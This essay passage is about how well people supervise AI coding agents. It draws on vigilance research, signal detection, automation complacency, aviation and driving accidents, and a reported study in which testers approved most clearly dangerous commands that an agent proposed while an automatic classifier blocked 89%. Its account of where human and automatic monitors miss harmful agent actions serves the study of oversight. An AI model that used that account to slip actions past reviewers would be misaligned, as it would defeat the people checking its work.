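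Fewer interventions can be a good sign. In the company's internal data, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, by Claude's own assessment, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A supervisor may intervene less out of negligence or because a better agent needs less correction, so the number of interventions alone isn't enough to judge the supervisor.

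### Several agents at once

The same study helps show how many agents a programmer could have run at once. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so if she needed another 45 seconds to read the result and type the next instruction, her fan-out would be 2. She could have run more only during long turns, which were rare. In early January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes.

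Neglect times have since grown. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, says that a classifier now checks each action by default and blocks those that look harmful, so the percentages from February describe an older arrangement. It also says the agent works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. For agents that used to run for 2 minutes and need 4 minutes of attention, that would raise fan-out from 1.5 to 5.5.

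The article describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually opens three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. He still reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. His number of sessions is close to the four agents in the programmer's example, but he is one satisfied customer on a vendor's website, and the article does not report how many faults he or the classifier missed.

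Zhou also left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three sets of proposed changes in the morning. Fan-out is calculated with a fixed interaction time, but an agent that works longer usually produces more changes for someone to read. Suppose the programmer needs 2 minutes to remember what an agent was doing, plus one minute of reading for every 5 minutes that it worked. After 20 minutes of neglect she needs 6 minutes, and fan-out is 4.3. After three hours she needs 38 minutes, and fan-out is 5.7. Fan-out never reaches 6, however long the agents can run, because six agents would produce work faster than she could review it. To supervise six or more, she would have to read a smaller share of each agent's work.

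## Why do people miss the failures they are there to catch?

A supervisor who reads less of each agent's work will miss any failures in the part she skips. But people also miss failures that appear on a screen in front of them, even when they know what to look for and have nothing else to do.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay while radar observers watched for the blips of German submarines. The observers were thoroughly trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his first results in 1948.

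In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth built. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one every second. Now and then it took a double step, which the person watching had to report. Shalev gives the rate as 12 double steps in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, so about one step in 100 or one in 150 was a double step, depending on the source.

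Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments found it too. In most of them the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detection falls from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two from around 70% to a little over 50%.

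Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Another group, who had to listen for a telephone while they watched, did worse overall but improved sharply when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. Mackworth warned a third group to expect more signals after an hour, when a second display would show an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, but the warning made no difference. Knowing in advance that a period matters doesn't seem to be enough to keep a person alert through it.

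### Exhausted or under-stimulated?

There are two main explanations of the decrement. According to overload theories, as *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes them, watching is hard work that draws on a limited pool of mental resources, and a continuous task leaves no time to refill it. According to underload theories, watching demands so little that people start to respond automatically and their minds wander.

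Some findings fit the overload explanation better. People watching for a rare signal do worse, and decline faster, when more harmless events pass each minute. This is true even when the proportion of signals stays the same, so the extra events seem to be tiring in themselves. People also find these tasks effortful and stressful. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early underload theories, which blamed monotony for lowering arousal, couldn't explain this, though later theories of mind-wandering can.

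Overload theories do not easily explain why Mackworth's telephone message improved people's performance at once, since it gave them no rest. They also do not easily explain several experiments from the 1960s in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours. According to these theories, this should have tired people faster than watching one clock, but their performance hardly declined, although they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment from the same period, however, the performance of people who watched three displays began to decline from the first signal.

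A newer proposal, the resource-control theory, combines the two. It proposes that people gradually lose the ability to keep their attention on the task, rather than running out of attention, so more of it goes to their own thoughts. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested the theory and found that the two declined together. That fits the theory, but the two declines could still have different causes. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every case, which seems right given how much the results change with the task.

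Designers should shorten supervisors' watches if fatigue makes them miss failures, and give them more to do if the cause is boredom. A programmer who approves an agent's commands all afternoon may be both tired and bored, since every prompt takes some effort to read and hardly any of them matters.

### Seeing a failure and reporting it

Mackworth counted missed signals, but a person can miss a signal because it looked like everything else or because it looked slightly odd and they decided not to report it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, distinguishes these cases by measuring both sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell signals from everything else, and the criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before they report one.

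Suppose x is how suspicious an action by the programmer's agent looks to her. Harmless actions have an average x of 0, and harmful ones have a higher average, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). In both groups, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Her sensitivity is d′, the distance between the two averages, and her criterion is k, the value of x above which she stops the agent.

The best place for k depends on how common harmful actions are and on what her mistakes cost. Let p be the proportion of actions that are harmful, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping is worthwhile when the evidence for harm, measured as the height of the harmful curve at x divided by the height of the harmless one, is greater than

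β = (1 − p)·F/(p·M).

For these two curves the ratio of heights is e^(d′x − d′²/2). Setting it equal to β and solving for x gives the best criterion,

k = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

If d′ is 2, the results are as follows.

| Harmful actions | Cost of a miss | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Same as a false alarm | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 times a false alarm | 44% | 1.6% |
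| 1 in 1,000 | Same as a false alarm | 0.7% | Less than 0.001% |

Her eyesight and knowledge are the same in all three rows. In the last row she makes as few mistakes as possible by letting through more than 99% of the harmful actions. If she kept the criterion from the first row, she would stop about 159 harmless actions in every 1,000 to catch, on average, less than one harmful one. When failures are rare, "all is well" is nearly always the right answer, so it makes sense to report problems often only if missing a failure would be very harmful.

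People in experiments seem to adjust this way. In 1978 the psychologist Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found that observers usually begin by reporting more signals than there are. They then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are, which accounts for much of the decline in detections. The adjustment also depends on practice before the watch. People who practised with frequent signals detect more than people who practised with rare ones, whatever the signal rate during the watch.

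Researchers have disputed since 1963 whether sensitivity falls as well. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that only the criterion changed during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported a loss of sensitivity. In 1979 Parasuraman found such losses only in tasks where events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found them in many more kinds of task. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in many modern experiments give almost no false alarms from the start. When these people become more reluctant to report anything, their detections can fall but their false alarms can't, so their calculated sensitivity falls even if their actual sensitivity doesn't.

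A third possibility is that the person has briefly stopped looking. Such lapses reduce both detections and false alarms, so researchers using the usual measures can easily mistake them for a loss of sensitivity or a stricter criterion. A 2021 analysis that estimated all three together found evidence for each. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies using the same method consistently found only the stricter criterion and the lapses. These two therefore have better support than a general loss of sensitivity. They also call for different remedies, because raising the penalty for a miss might change someone's criterion but can't help with a prompt they never read.

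### When most alarms are false

Rare failures also cause trouble if a machine does the watching and calls the supervisor only when something looks wrong, because most of its alarms can be false. Suppose one agent action in 1,000 is harmful, and an automatic monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless actions, so only 90 of its 5,085 flags, or 1.8%, mark harmful actions.

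The monitor is still useful, because a flagged action is about 18 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But a supervisor who spends a minute on each flag will work for 85 hours to find 90 harmful actions. If she dismisses every flag unread, she will be right more than 98% of the time. For half the flags to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about 0.09% of harmless actions instead of 5%. A designer who wants people to take alarms seriously may therefore gain more by reducing the 5% false alarm rate than by raising the 90% detection rate.

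The monitor also lets ten harmful actions through unflagged, and the supervisor is as unlikely to see them as the failures that never triggered an alert on the developer's dashboard.

### Watching a machine that usually works

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people catch the failures an automatic monitor misses while they do other work. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. Most of them steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For one group the system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for another it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

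When people monitored automation while doing other tasks, those whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied in reliability. The experimenters called this complacency. Other participants, who had only the monitoring to do, detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. So the busier participants must have missed failures because they were attending to something else, not because they were bored or the failures were hard to see. A programmer who answers her email while an agent works is in much the same position.

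Watching may also be harder than steering even when it is a person's only task. Around 1980, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel compared people who tracked a target by hand with people who watched an autopilot do it. Both groups had to report when the machine suddenly began to respond differently, and those steering by hand noticed sooner. This is probably because someone steering can feel their usual corrections begin to overshoot. Someone watching has only the screen to go by, and a good autopilot may correct so well that the screen hardly changes.

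This advantage applies to faults that change how the machine handles. Steering wouldn't help a helmsman notice that his orders named the wrong port. Many of an AI agent's faults are like that error, such as competently editing the wrong file, so the experiment is weaker evidence about agents than about aircraft. It still suggests that a programmer who wrote the shop's discount code herself, and had to run it at every step, would notice some changes that she would miss in an agent's log.

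### Is it complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency" in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as saying that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A person with several things to watch must look away from each of them some of the time, and so can miss a failure without being careless. They argued that to show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often the person should have looked and then show that they looked less often.

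The formula for the best interval between looks shows how strong this objection is. The programmer whose agent went wrong once in 100 minutes did best to look every 20 minutes. If a better agent goes wrong only once in 10,000 minutes, and nothing else changes, she should look every 200 minutes. Her combined loss from checking and from unnoticed faults falls by nine-tenths, but each fault now goes unnoticed for 100 minutes on average instead of 10. Someone investigating one of those faults would find that she hadn't checked the agent for an hour or more, and might well call her complacent even though she had followed the best strategy.

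*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* made the comparison that Moray and Inagaki asked for. It calculated the best pattern of looks for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automatic, and compared this with published data on what people had done. In that simulation the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation lost more by departing from it than the others did, which counts against the idea that they were allocating their attention well. But they came closer to the best pattern over time, when growing complacency should have moved them further from it.

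In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey kept the term "complacency" but explained it mainly through attention. They reported that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't remove it. They linked it to automation bias, in which people fail to act because a decision aid gave no warning, or act wrongly because it gave bad advice. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals.

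If the effect occurs in experts and survives practice, it can't be merely a beginner's mistake. But this doesn't refute Moray and Inagaki, since experts might keep looking away from reliable automation because doing so is usually worthwhile. Despite their dispute over the word, both sides expect a busy person to be slow to notice the rare failures of a machine that usually works, and neither gives a designer much reason to think that telling people to be careful will help.

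### One dangerous command in a session

These experiments all used clocks, lights and simulated cockpits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a test with approval prompts from a coding agent. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

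The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to calculate how many both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Automatic check blocked | Automatic check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

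A person and the automatic check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If their refusals had been unrelated to whether the check blocked a command, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands the check missed were evidently harder for people to catch too, so adding a person behind it gives less protection than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

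The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check blocked the same share throughout. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but signal detection theory also predicts it for a sensible observer. Someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are, and then sees 50 harmless ones in a row, should estimate about a one in 52 chance that the next is dangerous.

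Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell from its figures which possible cause explains the misses. Testers who read only about one prompt in seven, but recognised the danger when they did, would have stopped roughly 14% of the dangerous commands. Testers who read every prompt but could hardly tell a dangerous command from a safe one might have stopped the same share. A clearer prompt would help the second group but would do little for the first, because they would still skip most prompts.

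With more than a thousand testers, the 13.6% is unlikely to be off by more than about two percentage points through chance, but the study's design has weaknesses. Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, and announced the result and the change together. The testers had no data or projects of their own at risk, and a programmer may read more carefully when a command could delete her own work. But she also has no evaluator watching, and months of good experience with an agent may have made her less careful than someone new to it.

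The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have had longer tasks, or may have got that far because they approved everything quickly. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to choose the position of the dangerous command at random before each session, and include only testers who would reach the later position whichever one they were assigned. We would learn much more from such an experiment, run by a group with no stake in the product on programmers working on their own code, than from another thousand paid testers.

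### What the approval rate shows

Anthropic also reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the prompts for individual actions. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone is poor evidence of fatigue. If one prompt in 1,000 asks for something harmful, a perfect supervisor who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click by reflex. The experiment is much better evidence of reflexive approval, because the right answer in it was to refuse.

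The 97% also leaves out the prompts that users have chosen not to see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users often see no prompt in which they could notice a dangerous command.

When the agent presents plans for approval, however, users reject 39% of them, so they are evidently willing to refuse when they see something to object to. This figure doesn't measure how often they detect danger, since people also turn down safe plans that aren't what they want, as the programmer did when she struck out the step about rewriting the tests. But a plan describes the work at a level where she can compare it with what she intended, which a single shell command often doesn't. And if four plans in ten need changing, she has good reason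 to expect a problem in the next one and read it properly, whereas her experience with commands has taught her not to expect one.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic conceded in an earlier article that handing approval to the automatic check is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully. The experiment doesn't show how well such a person would do, because it measured ordinary approval. The testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so few of them can have been checking carefully then.

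## Why is it hard to take back control?

A supervisor who notices a failure in time may still be unable to deal with it. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation removes the experience a person needs to take over from it.

### What the designer leaves over

Her argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, often including responding when something goes wrong. These are usually the hardest parts of the job, and the operator must now do them without the easier work that used to prepare him for them.

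An operator who runs a plant by hand practises all day. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. She argues that an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may become an inexperienced one, because the finer skills of judging how large a correction to make, and when, fade without use. If the process starts to oscillate after the operator takes over, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged the correction.

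The crossover model shows how lack of practice could make an operator's control unstable. Practised people on rate-controlled machines worked at about 54% of the stability limit. If lack of practice hypothetically doubled their delay and they kept the same gain, they would exceed the limit, and each swing of the machine would be larger than the last.

The operator also loses current knowledge of the plant. Someone in continuous control remembers predictions and decisions about what the process will do next, and these take time to build up. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have that time, and probably needs more skill than usual because the plant is unlikely to be behaving normally.

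The operator may not even be able to check the machine. If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

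Her paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, some of which suggest that automation can also leave people better prepared. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot reported less planning in abnormal environmental conditions but more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think.

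Someone might fail to take over for three different reasons. They may have lost track of the situation, in which case they can recover if there is time to look around. They may have lost the skill they need, and more time to look around won't restore it. Or they may be wrong about what the machine is set to do, in which case they may act quickly and skilfully and still make things worse.

### Losing track of the situation

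In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. They varied how much control the program had over the decisions. People with low awareness of the situation took longer to decide what to do after the program failed, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had stopped working things out for themselves and begun to receive information passively. Researchers call the difficulty of taking over after automation fails the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

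The review by Onnasch and colleagues supports the view that people lose awareness as automation increases, but it draws mostly on studies of students. The nuclear operators studied by Jamieson and Skraaning became more aware instead, perhaps because experts use the time that automation frees to look at more of the plant. The evidence for lost awareness is therefore stronger for people who hand over decisions in a task they have only just learned.

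Even an expert may lack the knowledge that comes from having done the last few steps. A programmer who stops an agent halfway through a function has to work out from the file what to write next, which she would already know if she had written the first half herself.

### Losing the skill

Bainbridge expected both manual and diagnostic skills to fade. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse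 on these tasks.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. Their results still suggest that Bainbridge's warning about skill loss was more accurate for diagnosis than for manual control, at least for people who learned to fly by hand first. She also worried that later generations would never acquire the old skills that former manual operators relied on, and a test of experienced pilots can't show whether she was right.

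A larger medical study did compare performance before and after people began to use automation. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* on doctors at four Polish centres who had started to use AI to help find growths in the bowel. The study covered only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

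With so many examinations, a gap of six percentage points is unlikely to come from chance alone. However, nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find. The doctors may also have been as skilled as before but made less effort once they were used to having help. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but it is weaker evidence that the doctors had lost a skill.

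### Mistaking the machine's mode

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine is trying to do or how it responds to commands. An autopilot in heading mode holds a compass heading, while in navigation mode it follows a programmed route. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which strayed into Soviet airspace in 1983 and was shot down by a Soviet fighter. Barshi, a NASA researcher and pilot, writes that the plane was probably lost in part because the crew did not recognise that their Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode.

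An autopilot in the wrong mode follows the wrong reference, like the undersea vehicle with the mistyped heading. If it holds a heading 5° off the route, the aircraft will be about 87 km off course after 1,000 km. This can happen even if the crew have lost none of their flying skill, and they may have hours to notice the error.

Barshi reports that the automation surprises researchers described in the 1980s still happen, although airliners display their modes and airlines put great effort into teaching pilots the sequence of modes. One reason is that a wrong setting often has no immediate visible effect. Bainbridge notes that people who steer by hand correct many of their mistakes within seconds because they see the results, but that people setting up automatic equipment make the same kinds of mistake and may get no such feedback.

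Much of what researchers know about mode confusion comes from accidents and incidents, which show that it can be deadly but not how often pilots notice a wrong mode and correct it.

### A hand on the wheel

Researchers who study automated cars measure takeover time, which runs from a request to take over, or the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) includes 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 30 metres a second travels about 82 metres in that mean time.

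Many of the studies compared two conditions in the same experiment.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover in the experiment | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | −1.41 s |

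The figures for closed eyes and for the type of request each come from five or fewer studies.

Drivers took longer when they had more time, so takeover time isn't a fixed human delay like the instructor pilot's 0.14 seconds. The average was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. In the study with the longest average, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds. They could surely have grabbed the wheel sooner but had no reason to. An engineer would be wrong to treat 2.72 seconds as the time people need, because it also reflects how long drivers chose to take.

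A quick takeover may still be a bad one. Takeover time runs only until the driver's first action. At that point, the car may still be heading for the obstacle, and the driver may not know whether the next lane is free. The driver may also steer too sharply at first. A driver has regained control only when they understand the situation well enough to choose the right path and can keep the car on it.

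Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, says the meta-analysis found that longer time budgets generally improve takeover performance. But Martens and Zhang, who helped carry it out, state in their 2020 slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that it examined takeover time and not takeover quality. The evidence that longer time budgets improve quality comes from smaller reviews, including a 2015 review of eleven studies, whose reviewers judged less than 7 seconds too little for a fully distracted driver. A 2017 review of 17 studies suggested that 10 seconds was adequate.

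Martens and Zhang also warn that averages don't show the slowest drivers, who are the ones likely to crash. If individual times averaged 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, nearly 2% of drivers would take more than 7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more variation, so anything that slows the average driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, where a late response, unlike one in a simulator, can hurt someone.

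### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. This account follows the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

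| Time (UTC) | What happened | What the crew could observe |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust; one copilot takes the controls and raises the nose | False speeds; two brief stall warnings |
| 02:10:16 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds and names the new flight-control mode | The aircraft climbing; the nose rising to 11° |
| 02:10:36 | The left speed display recovers | 223 knots on the left; a wrong speed on the standby display |
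| 02:10:51 | The flying copilot applies full thrust and again raises the nose | A continuous stall warning; about 15 seconds later, three matching speeds |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns | Within seconds, no valid speeds and no stall warning; a rapid loss of height |
| About 02:12:17 | The flying copilot lowers the nose | Valid speeds again; the stall warning again |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea | |

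A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The pilot must then lower the nose. The copilot mostly did the opposite, and after the captain returned, every valid measurement of the angle of attack was above 35°.

The pilot said "I have the controls" as soon as the autopilot disconnected and acted at once, so his takeover was excellent by the measure used in driving studies. But he moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go, and he put the aircraft into a climb that slowed it by about 50 knots in half a minute. By about 02:11:06, all three speed displays agreed and the original fault was over. By then the crew had a much larger error to correct, and they never identified it.

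The stall warning was also misleading, and the cockpit had no gauge for the angle of attack. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the speed measurements became invalid, even though the aircraft was by then more deeply stalled. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right correction, the measurements recovered and the warning came back. A pilot who judged his corrections by the warning would therefore have been in a positive feedback loop, since the wrong action could silence it. The recordings can't show whether the copilot reasoned this way.

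All three causes may have played a part. In the previous 30 days the flying copilot had flown 61 hours but made only two take-offs and one landing, so he probably had little recent practice at flying by hand. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, which suggests that they had lost track of the situation. The flight controls had also changed from normal to alternate mode, in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. The other copilot announced this change within 11 seconds, but the flying copilot may not have understood what it meant.

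### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car's operator had only a few seconds to react and was looking at her phone, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes and were paying attention throughout. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the timeline in seconds before impact.

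About 6 seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards the phone, on which she was streaming a television show. The car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that its normal braking could not prevent it. Uber's engineers had designed it not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, and to rely on the operator instead. The operator looked up about 1 second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car was travelling at 39 mph, and the pedestrian died.

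The road was lit, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber's operator could therefore have observed the relevant state by looking ahead. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor.

But the design could work only if she had already seen the danger. When the software began relying on her, the car was traveling at about 40 mph and was some 70 feet from the pedestrian, too close for any plausible handover to give her control in time. She had 1.2 seconds left, less than half the average takeover time in the driving studies. Even with the fastest average takeover, 0.69 seconds, the brakes would have had only half a second to work.

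### The failures people prevent

These accidents are a biased sample, since investigators don't write long reports about flights on which the crew dealt with a fault and landed. The BEA also studied other A330s and A340s that had temporarily lost their speed readings in cruise, and those crews kept or regained control.

Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA made this argument more generally in 2019. They cited an earlier estimate that pilots deal with an equipment malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, or 200,000 in every million, while accidents number only a few per million. Researchers who study only accidents therefore see almost nothing of what people do when they succeed.

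Most of the 200,000 malfunctions that pilots handle in every million flights are probably minor, and an aircraft might survive many of them with nobody at the controls. But if just one in 1,000 would otherwise have led to a crash, pilots would be preventing 200 accidents per million flights, far more than actually happen. Counting interventions can't give the true figure, because it depends on what would have happened without them.

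The same caution applies to the takeover experiments, because they mostly test sudden failures that leave only a few seconds to respond, which is when people perform worst. Bainbridge wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The case for keeping a human supervisor is therefore strongest where the process can wait while they think.

### Practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, she recommended teaching general problem-solving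 strategies.

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people took back control one second faster on their second attempt than on their first. This shows that practice helps quickly, but not that the benefit lasts for months or carries over to a different failure. Both copilots of Air France 447 had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the six months before the accident, but they didn't recognise that they needed the procedure for it. Training should therefore also include recognising a failure without being told which one to expect.

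In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea by arguing that the usual remedies of training, procedures and design can also add to the problems they are meant to solve. For example, a long list of procedures can make it harder to find the one that fits. This is a reason to test a remedy on the people who must take over, but not to stop training them.

### Time to take over

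A gradual handover gives the person time to look around before they have to act. If the automated part of a route ends in a minute, the car can warn the driver and keep steering while they put down the phone and check the mirrors, until they are ready to take over. The evidence, which comes mostly from simulators, favours longer warnings. Shared control might make the change even smoother, but there is little solid evidence for it.

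None of this works if the machine doesn't detect that it is about to fail. Bainbridge's advice for such cases depends on how quickly the failure must be handled. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If they have less time than that, well-practised responses may hold the process steady while they think. If a failure takes only seconds, the machine must respond by itself. Bainbridge wrote that if engineers can't make that response reliable, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

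### Showing the machine's limits

A good inner loop can hide a growing fault by correcting its effects. Suppose hull damage pulls a ship's bow harder and harder to one side, and the autopilot needs 2° more rudder each minute to hold a course of 090°. If the rudder stops at 35°, the compass reads 090° for about 17 minutes, and then the ship begins to turn. An officer who watches only the compass will take over when the rudder is already at its limit, so she can't steer the ship straight either. An alarm at 25° of rudder would give her five minutes to slow down or call for help.

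Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems watch for such unusual movements and fail obviously instead of gradually getting worse unnoticed. Barshi asks for displays that show the machine's current state, any change it is about to make and any condition preventing an expected change. The Tempe car's software showed a sign of this kind when it repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian. An alert when that began might have given the operator several seconds to react instead of one. But alerts for every object that was hard to classify might be mostly false alarms.

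Sound and vibration seem to get a faster response than a light or message alone, but a warning can get people's attention without telling them what to do. The stall warning on Air France 447 sounded for nearly a minute, yet the crew did not recover from the stall. Designers therefore need to test whether people choose the right action after a warning, as well as how quickly they respond.

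## Does the control model fit AI agents?

The evidence on monitoring and takeover comes mostly from aircraft, industrial plants, cars and laboratory displays. It applies to the supervisor of an AI agent only if the agent resembles those systems in the ways that affect monitoring and takeover.

### The case for the model

An agent acts, observes the result and acts again, while a person gives it a goal and corrects it when its work departs from what they want. This is supervisory control, with software in place of the mechanical arm. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) uses the same loop to describe both the person and the AI, and treats AI as a continuation of automation. If a neural network runs a heating system, the householder may lose track of when the heater comes on, but people also lost track of simpler automation. The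 network is harder to understand, which makes the problem worse but doesn't change its structure.

Much of the theory applies to AI agents, because delay, observability and limited attention constrain the programmer in the same way whatever kind of program she supervises.

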